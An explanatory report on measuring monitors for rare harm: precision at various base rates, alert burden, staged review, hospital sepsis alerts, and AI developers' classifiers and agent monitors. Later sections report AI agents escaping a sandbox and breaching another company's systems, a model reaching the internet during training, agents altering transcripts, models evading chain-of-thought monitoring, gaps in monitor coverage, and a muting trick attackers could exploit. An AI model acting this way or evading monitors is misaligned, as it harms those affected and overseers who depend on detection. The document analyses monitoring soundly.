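Developers seldom know the base rate in deployment, but they can show what their test results would mean at several plausible ones. For a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1%, a million sessions a day would give:

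| Base rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Alerts per true case | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 1,112 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,089 | 0.89% | 112 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 12 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100 | 18,900 | 48% | 2.1 | 0.62 |

The number of alerts hardly changes across the first three rows, while precision changes almost a hundredfold. A company that knows only that harm is rare can therefore estimate how many alerts it must review, but not how many of them will be true positives.

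The calculation should also include the uncertainty in the test results. If ten of 1,000 harmless test sessions triggered false alerts, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the company might get 5,000 false alerts a day with a precision of 1.8%, or 18,000 with a precision of 0.5%.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score | Publish with it |
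|---|---|---|
| Which detector ranks cases better across all thresholds? | ROC area | How the developer chose the harmless items |
| Which detector puts more true cases at the top of this collection? | Precision-recall area | The collection's base rate |
| How much harm will the monitor catch within the review budget? | Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate | The limit and the data used to set the threshold |
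| How many alerts will be true? | Precision | The assumed base rates |
| Is the monitor better than none, or than reading everything? | Net benefit | The number of false alerts that one catch justifies |

For a monitor for rare harm, the best headline figure is sensitivity at a false-positive rate that the company running it can handle, reported with precision at several base rates. F1 and the product of sensitivity and specificity are poor substitutes, because the company can't work out from either one how much harm it will catch or how many alerts it must read.

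## How many false alarms can reviewers and users bear?

Half a minute may be enough to read a title and abstract, but an agent session with dozens of actions probably takes longer. At five minutes each, the monitor's 10,089 daily alerts would take about 840 hours to review, which would require 105 people working eight-hour shifts. They would find 90 harmful sessions, or one for about every nine hours of work.

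Most companies have to start from the number of reviewers they can afford. Suppose this one can review 500 alerts a day, which takes five or six people. That sets a ceiling on the false-positive rate:

highest false-positive rate = (review budget − true alerts) / harmless sessions

If the monitor still caught 90 harmful sessions a day, its false-positive rate could be at most (500 − 90) / 999,900, or about 0.04%, compared with the current 1%.

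The company could raise the existing monitor's threshold until it produced only 500 alerts, but this would lower sensitivity. If scores follow the bell curves assumed in the comparison of summary scores, sensitivity would drop from 90% to about 61%, and the 500 alerts would contain about 61 harmful sessions. That is still much better than keeping the old threshold and reading the first 500 alerts to arrive, which would contain four or five harmful sessions on average.

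The budget also has to cover busy periods. Hospitals had a 43% increase in alerts in 2020. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day and the same increase brings it 715. With no new reviewers, it would have a backlog of three days' work after a week.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their results imply these counts:

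| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That precision is poor for a condition that affected 7% of stays, a base rate 700 times that of the running example.

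Even the 843 correct alerts often didn't help, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have evaluated about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

The figure of eight assumes that staff evaluate each flagged patient once. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical safety, the same study found that staff who responded to every alert would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. The site also gives 15 evaluations, not eight, for a single alert per patient, but 15 is inconsistent with a precision of 12%.

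Epic had reported a ROC area of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan test found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's labels. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, so a prediction could count as correct even if clinicians had already noticed the sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis in two county emergency departments came after its onset.

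Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. With the threshold set at each health system to give 60% sensitivity, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same sensitivity. The paper's figures imply that the new version flagged about 5% to 19% of patients.

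The alert burden depended heavily on how soon sepsis had to follow for an alert to count as true:

| Time allowed | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| The whole hospital stay | 4 to 8 |

A team that is only choosing patients for a watchlist can use the last row, while the first row is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act now.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. They think the usual count by patient is too favourable, partly because it ignores false alerts that came more than eight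 hours before a patient developed sepsis.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues tried muting, the ROC area fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that false alerts early in a stay suppressed later correct ones. An AI company that muted an account after a false alert would run the same risk, and a careful attacker could trigger a harmless alert to mute the ones that follow.

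The alert burden can also change while the detector stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, the 43% increase mentioned above, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, though correct alerts also take up nurses' time.

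### What security analysts call a false positive

Analysts in security operations centres read alarms to defend computer networks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Some centres with fewer than 20 analysts received more than 100,000 alerts a day. Reading every alert individually would have given each analyst less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift. In practice, software combines many alerts into fewer alarms before an analyst looks at them.

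The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey respondent similarly said that only one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, but another said that 50 of every 200 were legitimate.

The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports an event that didn't happen. In what one analyst called a "benign trigger", the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to tolerate it. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

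Both kinds take time to review, but they need different remedies. If an AI company's monitor flags a security tester who has permission to attack a network, a more accurate reading of the session won't help, because the monitor has already identified the activity correctly and lacks only the information that it was permitted. Some rules are harder to fix. One analyst described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off a database-attack alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data, and the analysts couldn't safely switch the rule off.

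These interviews are good evidence of how analysts think about alarms but weak evidence of how common false alarms are. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false positives a major problem.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

In 2013, attackers used malware to steal customers' card data from Target, a US retailer. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target's new detection software had raised an alarm about the malware. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Earlier false alarms may have made the team sceptical, but we can't tell from one case whether they did.

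*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual explanation for the cry-wolf effect, in which operators respond to alarms more slowly or less often after seeing many false ones. Designers set thresholds low so that alarm systems miss as little as possible, and the resulting false alarms reduce operators' trust.

The experiments are less consistent than the theory. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings to make way for an approaching emergency vehicle. Drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster at the third warning than those who had received at least one false alarm. But drivers who had received two false alarms did no worse than those who had received one. We would expect these two groups to differ if trust fell steadily with each false alarm, although two false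 alarms are too few to rule out a difference.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports that people ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. It cites some driving studies that found less compliance when false alarms were common and others that found little difference. Another driving study it cites found that some false alarms were better than none, because people who didn't fully trust the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

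False alarms can reduce people's response to true ones, but the studies don't identify a precision at which people stop responding. Axelsson's figure of about 50% for a security officer is a guess. Drivers, who react within seconds, may also respond to false alarms differently from reviewers whose job is to read a queue.

Loss of attention matters because the harm a company catches depends on both the monitor and the people reading its alerts:

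overall sensitivity = monitor's sensitivity × share of true alerts that people act on

If reviewers acted on only 60% of the true alerts from a monitor with 90% sensitivity, they would act on 54% of all real cases. A monitor with 75% sensitivity and fewer false alarms would do better if reviewers acted on 90% of its true alerts, because they would then act on about 68% of real cases.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital whose first sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. For the replacement, the developers chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below their target of 80%.

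### Staged review

A company can have a second detector check the first one's alerts, which reduces how much reviewers have to read without giving up as much sensitivity. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, has four layers.

Suppose the first stage has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. In the running example, it passes on 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones. The second stage has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, about 86 true alerts and 200 false ones remain. Precision is then 30%, and review takes about 24 person-hours a day instead of 841.

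The second stage can use much more compute per session than the first, because it reads only about one session in 99. It could be a larger model that also uses the account's history, while the first stage must use little enough compute to run on every session. Hospitals can use a person as the second stage. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside to separate true alerts from false ones.

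Independence is an optimistic assumption here too, because the developer may have measured the 2% on ordinary harmless sessions, while the second stage sees only the ones that fooled the first. The table shows what happens if the second stage wrongly flags more of them while still catching 90% of the harmful sessions it receives:

| Share of the first stage's false alerts that the second repeats | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review hours a day |
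|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 86 | 200 | 30% | 24 |
| 20% | 86 | 2,000 | 4.1% | 174 |
| 100% | 86 | 9,999 | 0.85% | 840 |

At 20%, the company would need more than seven times as many reviewers as it had planned, and at 100%, the second stage would save almost no work.

Correlated misses have a different effect, which depends on how the two stages are combined. The first stage misses five harmful sessions a day, and the second would miss ten if it read everything. When both stages must flag a session, overlap between their misses helps slightly. The company misses ten sessions a day if the second stage's ten include the first stage's five, and about 14 if the errors are independent. Overlap increases the number of misses when the second detector is a backstop that reads all traffic and can raise an alert by itself. Together, the two detectors would then miss one harmful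 session every two days with independent errors, and five a day with complete overlap.

The developer can measure how much the two stages' false alerts overlap by testing the second stage on harmless sessions that the first stage flagged. If both stages prompt the same language model with the same transcript, they are likely to share mistakes. They should share fewer if the second stage checks different evidence, such as whether the agent's code deleted anything.

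Human reviewers, the last stage, also make mistakes. In Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 security staff judged real alarms and were right in 83% of cases. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, and their accuracy on those alarms is weak evidence of error rates elsewhere. But if reviewers were right about 83% of both the true and the false alerts left after two independent stages, they would confirm 71 harmful sessions and 34 harmless ones, so about a third of the company's confirmed cases would be harmless.

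### Ranking the alarms of agent monitors

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (October 2026), Yan, Gao and colleagues tested whether software could pick out the false alarms that agent monitors raise. They ran three monitors (AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard) on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, ATBench and TraceSafe. Across the four combinations of monitor and benchmark they studied, 239 of 510 alarms were false, meaning they came from safe runs. The share of false alarms in each combination ranged from 39.4% to 57.9%.

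They wanted to put the alarms most likely to be false at the top of the reviewers' list without labelling any of them. For each combination, they had 40 known-safe runs that the monitor had not flagged and a set of unlabelled alarms for training. Learning from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabeled learning. "Positive" here means safe, the reverse of its meaning in the rest of the evaluation.

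The difficulty is that the 40 known runs are ones the monitor got right. A program that learned to look for runs like them would mostly copy the monitor's own judgement, and so would miss the safe runs that the monitor found suspicious. The method tries to correct for this in three steps:

1. It shifts the known safe examples towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged runs, where they should look more like false alarms. It also avoids treating every alarm as unsafe during training, by giving less weight to alarms that might be safe.
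2. It trains several models, takes the median of their rankings, and trains one final model to follow that consensus.
3. It adjusts the final model's ranking by comparing the alarms with groups of known safe runs and with each other.

The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find by reading the first 5%, 10% or 20% of the list. The first row gives the averages for a random order.

| Order of the list | First 27 alarms | First 52 | First 104 |
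|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 | 24 | 49 |
| Monitor's own scores, least suspicious first | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| Second opinion from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model | 18 | 28 | 50 |
| PULDA, the strongest earlier method | 17 | 31 | 53 |
| The new method | 23 | 37 | 65 |

Ranking the alarms by the monitors' own scores was no better than a random order at finding false alarms. Raising the threshold to drop the lowest-scoring fifth would therefore have removed about the same share of true alarms as of false ones. In the running example, which uses bell curves, a higher threshold removes a much larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones. A second review by the language model helped at the top of the list but not over the first 104 alarms, so a second stage may not work as well as the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

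The new method is better, but not good enough to dismiss alarms automatically. If the company had discarded the first 104 alarms, it would have reviewed a fifth fewer alarms but missed 39 of the 271 true ones, or 14%. Yan and colleagues use the method only to change the order in which people review alarms. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the first 5% of the new method's list contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for PULDA.

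The paper loosely calls the 39.4% to 57.9% a "false-positive rate", but these figures are the shares of alarms that were false, or one minus precision. They depend on the proportion of benchmark runs that are unsafe, so we can't use them alone to predict how many alarms would be false in deployment. If a tenth of the benchmark runs had been unsafe and 47% of the alarms false, then about 99.9% of the same monitors' alarms would be false in the running example, with the same error rates. If half the runs had been unsafe, the figure would be 99.99%. The share could be lower in deployment if everyday harmless sessions are easier to judge than the harmless runs in a benchmark, but we can't determine that from the benchmark shares.

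### Costs to users

The burden of false alarms on users depends on what happens after an alert. It can be large even when reviewers have plenty of time, because hiring more reviewers doesn't help a user whose work the monitor has already interrupted.

If the monitor in the running example blocked every session it flagged, it would block 9,999 harmless sessions a day. Someone who started ten sessions on each of 250 working days would be wrongly blocked 25 times a year on average. With the two independent stages, whose combined false-positive rate is 0.02%, the average would be once every two years. But people whose work looks suspicious would be blocked more often than average. If 500 security professionals accounted for half of the two-stage monitor's 200 daily false alerts, each of them would be blocked about once every five days.

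Fear of such disruption can stop security teams from using automatic responses. Target's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because most centres distrust their alarms too much to let software take actions that could interrupt the business. False positives can therefore reduce protection even when no reviewer is tired, by making automatic responses too risky to use.

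Holding a session until someone has reviewed it replaces a block with a delay, which is tolerable only if reviewers keep up. With 10,089 alerts a day and a budget of 500 reviews, the queue would grow by more than 9,500 sessions a day and most users would never get an answer. Reviewers could clear 286 alerts a day, though a user flagged at night might still wait until morning. An automatic second stage would release most harmless sessions much sooner.

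An alert that blocks nothing can still affect the user, because a stranger may read a private conversation. In the two-stage example, reviewers would read the sessions of about 200 innocent users a day. A mistaken decision after the review is worse. If the company banned every account its reviewers confirmed, and they made errors at the rate in the earlier calculation, it would ban up to 34 innocent users a day. In the Met's facial recognition trials, officers stopped 14 people who were not the person on the watchlist. Counting the officers' time would not measure how the stops affected those people.

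These burdens also affect the choice of threshold. Net benefit depends on how many false alerts one catch is worth, and a company that based that number only on reviewers' wages would set it too high. It may also need different thresholds for different actions. A false alert that sends a session to a second model has almost no effect on the user, so the company can tolerate many of these, but far fewer that block a session and fewer still that close an account.

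## What do AI developers report about their classifiers and monitors?

A company needs to know a monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold it will use in order to predict its alert burden. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published figures for some of their systems, but they seldom report both rates for the same system at the same threshold, and they use different denominators to calculate them.

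In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, and a trajectory is the record of everything an agent did on a task.

| System | Unit | Detected or missed | Refusals or false alarms | Alerts and coverage | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Jailbreak attempt; conversation | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | — | 10,000 synthetic attempts; 5,000 real conversations |
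| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Request and reply together | — | 0.05% of traffic refused | — | Real traffic; over 1,700 hours of attacks by testers |
| Google DeepMind, probes for Gemini (2026) | User input | Over 1% of jailbreaks succeeded | — | Inputs only | Existing jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biological-misuse monitor (2025) | Conversation | 305 of 309 detected (98.7%) | — | — | Conversations that expert testers flagged |
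| OpenAI, coding-agent monitor (March 2026) | Trajectory | — | — | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months; standard internal deployments | Tens of millions of real trajectories |
| OpenAI, four-layer system (October 2026) | Varies by layer | One replayed incident detected | — | All internal coding-agent traffic; every training run and evaluation of the most capable models | Recorded incidents, simulated attacks, synthetic transcripts |

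*A dash marks a figure missing from the sources discussed below. None of them gives a precision on real traffic.*

### Classifiers that block misuse

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens requests to its Claude models, and Claude's replies, for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

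The 4.4% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so it measures Claude and the classifiers together. Claude resisted 14% of the attempts without the classifiers. If every attempt that beat the full system would also have beaten Claude alone, the classifiers stopped 1 − 4.4 / 86, or about 95%, of the attempts that Claude would have answered. Separating the classifiers' contribution from the combined result matters more for a model that already refuses most attempts. If only 10% had succeeded without the classifiers, a final rate of 4.4% would mean, by the same calculation, that the classifiers stopped 56% of them.

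The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The denominator is all 5,000 conversations in the sample, harmful or not, but almost all of them are harmless, so the figure is close to a false-positive rate. At that rate, the classifiers would refuse about 3,800 harmless sessions a day in the running example. However, the increase was only 19 refusals in the sample, and Anthropic didn't find it statistically significant.

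Some of the strongest evidence that the system resists attack comes from an early prototype. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a single approach that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The 0.38% comes from a different version, so quoting it beside the 3,000 hours conflates two systems.

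Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for the successor, or about 500 sessions a day in the running example. The successor uses much less compute because a probe reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours. The hours measure the testers' effort, but calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many harmful attempts they made and how many the system stopped.

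Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models have a similar design, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas having a second model of similar size read everything could double the compute. In both companies' designs, a language model then checks what the probes flag.

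The two sets of results still aren't comparable. Anthropic's system classifies each request together with its reply, while Google DeepMind's classifies only the input. Anthropic's probes are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's are meant to detect help with cyberattacks. The cyber task is harder because many harmful requests resemble ordinary programming questions. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

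A success rate of 1% per attempt doesn't mean that 99% of attackers fail, because attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the account.

### Monitors in OpenAI's system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for biological misuse. Experts spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information from the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of them.

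The 98.7% figure is strictly a sensitivity, because it is the share of known true cases that the monitor detected. With four misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97% to just over 99%. OpenAI acknowledged that the figure doesn't cover people who reword a request after the monitor blocks it. Without a false-positive rate at the same threshold, readers also can't tell whether the monitor is accurate or just blocks a large share of all requests.

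OpenAI's figures on deception mostly describe the model, not the monitor. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported deception in 2.1% of the model's responses, down from 4.8% for o3, an earlier model. These percentages are the share of all responses judged deceptive, so they are neither sensitivities nor false-positive rates. Errors in judging the responses can greatly distort these figures. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, almost half of a measured 2.1% would be false alarms.

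OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors that read a model's reasoning by the product of sensitivity and specificity discussed earlier, so readers can't recover either rate from the score.

A monitor's measured sensitivity may also go out of date when the monitored model changes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's November 2026 commentary on the system card for two OpenAI models, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A sensitivity measured on GPT-6 Astra could therefore overstate the sensitivity on GPT-6.2 Astra, even with the same monitor and threshold.

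### OpenAI's coding agents in March 2026

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access the company's systems, so OpenAI monitors these agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitoring system, which OpenAI disclosed in March. After a session ended, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agent's reasoning and tool use, then sent suspicious cases to people. Monitoring after the session helps investigators but can't stop harm while the session is running.

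*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour.

The false-positive rate for moderate alerts would be at most about 0.01%, even if there were only ten million trajectories and every moderate alert was false. That is a hundredth of the rate in the running example. There were about seven alerts a day on average, which a small team could read carefully.

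The low volume doesn't show that the monitor caught most of what it should have. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on real traffic. The absence of alerts at the highest severity could mean that no agent did anything that severe or that the monitor missed it. The red-teaming could have helped distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI had published how many provoked cases the monitor received and how many it flagged, readers could have calculated its sensitivity to those cases.

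### The four-layer system

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It described the expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI*, the system's first layer uses little computing power and each later layer uses more.

| Layer | Detector | What it does |
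|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activations |
| 1 | Reviewing model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | Investigating agent | Reads the agent's full history, runs code in isolation and reconstructs events |
| 3 | Automated investigation | On sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

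OpenAI tunes the probes for high sensitivity and accepts extra false alarms, which the later layers can remove. It is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

If the probes performed like the monitor in the running example, the sample would raise the share of harmful sessions reaching layer 1 only from 90% to 90.5%, so it would catch few of the harmful sessions that the probes miss.

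It is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss, using the sampling methods described earlier. The estimate can include only cases that the later layers recognise. If the reviewing model overlooks the same behaviour as the probes, OpenAI will count a missed case as harmless.

Two important workloads skip the probes and go straight to layer 1, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. They are frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models with rewards, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Probe errors can't affect either workload, but the 5% sample also doesn't measure detection in them. To estimate what layer 1 misses, OpenAI would need to sample the sessions that layer 1 clears.

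For these two workloads, the reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Frequent checks make late alerts less likely, but they let false alarms accumulate over a long session.

What counts as a false alarm also varies within the system. Layer 2 has a security investigator, which looks for cases that may need someone to step in, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying. Flagging an agent for misreporting its progress could be a true positive for the alignment investigator and a false alarm for the security investigator. A single precision figure for the whole system would hide that difference.

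OpenAI gives no number for its false alarms, but Diario TI reports that they prevent the company from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts on frontier training can page staff at any hour. For most other traffic, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours. Layer 1 covers all internal Codex traffic, but OpenAI has switched paging off for it, so even a correct alert there won't page anyone.

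OpenAI also doesn't lower the reward or remove the sample when a training sample triggers a monitor. Earlier research found that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. The monitor would then be less sensitive, but the drop in alerts would look like progress.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those running on Terra or Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol did better partly because the company had optimised the monitoring prompt for it. Developers of search filters created a similar bias when they tested their filters on the records they had used to build them. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell how large Sol's lead was or how many cases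 it missed.

Tests built from known failures can also miss new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not caught before deployment. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new evaluations.

### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

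OpenAI's most specific evidence for the new system concerns the July incident. Agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity with its new monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

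This shows that the new monitors can recognise this sequence of events early enough to matter, which is useful because an ordinary sensitivity figure leaves out timing. But it is only one case, and a system that caught just one in 20 such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching this one. OpenAI would need to test the monitors on 29 independent incidents, and detect them all, to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 90%.

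Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, says that outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the incident. Counting each as a separate case wouldn't solve the problem, because they all record the same incident and so show little about how the monitors would handle a different one. Henry also quotes the investigators' finding that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been altered by agents, though only on a small scale.

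When OpenAI tested the expanded system, it also knew from the incident what to look for, even if nobody adjusted the monitors to fit these transcripts. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI found no published independent validation of it. The recorded agents could not react to the new monitors, but live agents that knew about them might have behaved differently.

The replay doesn't give a false-positive rate either, because the recording contains an incident from the start. A monitor that alerted on every cybersecurity evaluation within 30 minutes would have passed. Running the same monitors at the same threshold on a few weeks of uneventful evaluations would show how many false alerts they raise.

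Whether an alert leads to action depends on who receives it and when. OpenAI now uses round-the-clock paging only for frontier training, but the July incident began in an evaluation. An alert that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday and wasn't seen until 9 a.m. on Monday would wait 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

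A case from September is better evidence because the monitors were running live. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

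This case doesn't show the monitors' sensitivity either, because missed incidents are much less likely than detected ones to become known. If the monitors had missed three similar escapes that month, OpenAI might not know, and its public record could look the same. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that "monitors may miss misbehavior" and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

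### Traffic that the monitors didn't read

Diario TI reports that the original Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so the incident was not a case of active monitors failing to recognise it.

In its August report on the incident, which Henry quotes, OpenAI said that the monitoring system it had by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry concludes that the incident is no evidence against monitoring a model's written reasoning. That is a fair conclusion about the detector, which never received the incident's traffic. An evaluation of the monitor on the traffic it reads would leave the incident out, but an evaluation of OpenAI's monitoring as a whole would count it as a missed case.

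OpenAI explains that its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and training runs of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest workloads, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Covering the riskiest traffic first makes sense when monitoring is expensive, but its success depends on how well the company judges where the risk lies. The July incident began outside the monitored workloads.

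Two outside researchers, one from METR (which evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), tried to measure how much OpenAI's monitors covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on their three weeks of work, with access to OpenAI's code, monitoring prompts and staff. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so their results don't describe the four-layer version.

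According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR's main estimate is that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when they ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. OpenAI has published a coverage figure of 99.9%, but that is a share of a different total, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

If the monitor in the running example could read only 75% of sessions, and harmful sessions were evenly spread, it would catch about 68 of the 100 harmful sessions a day. Raising coverage to 94% would increase that to about 85, whereas raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% with coverage still at 75% would increase it only to about 74.

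The researchers also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Testing the monitor on sample transcripts would not have revealed this, because the problem was in which activity reached the monitor. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities the researchers found and is still working on one. METR has not checked the fixes.

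The expanded system covers much more. OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI says it monitors "most" workloads. Its description doesn't show whether any unmonitored workloads carry more or less risk than the rest.

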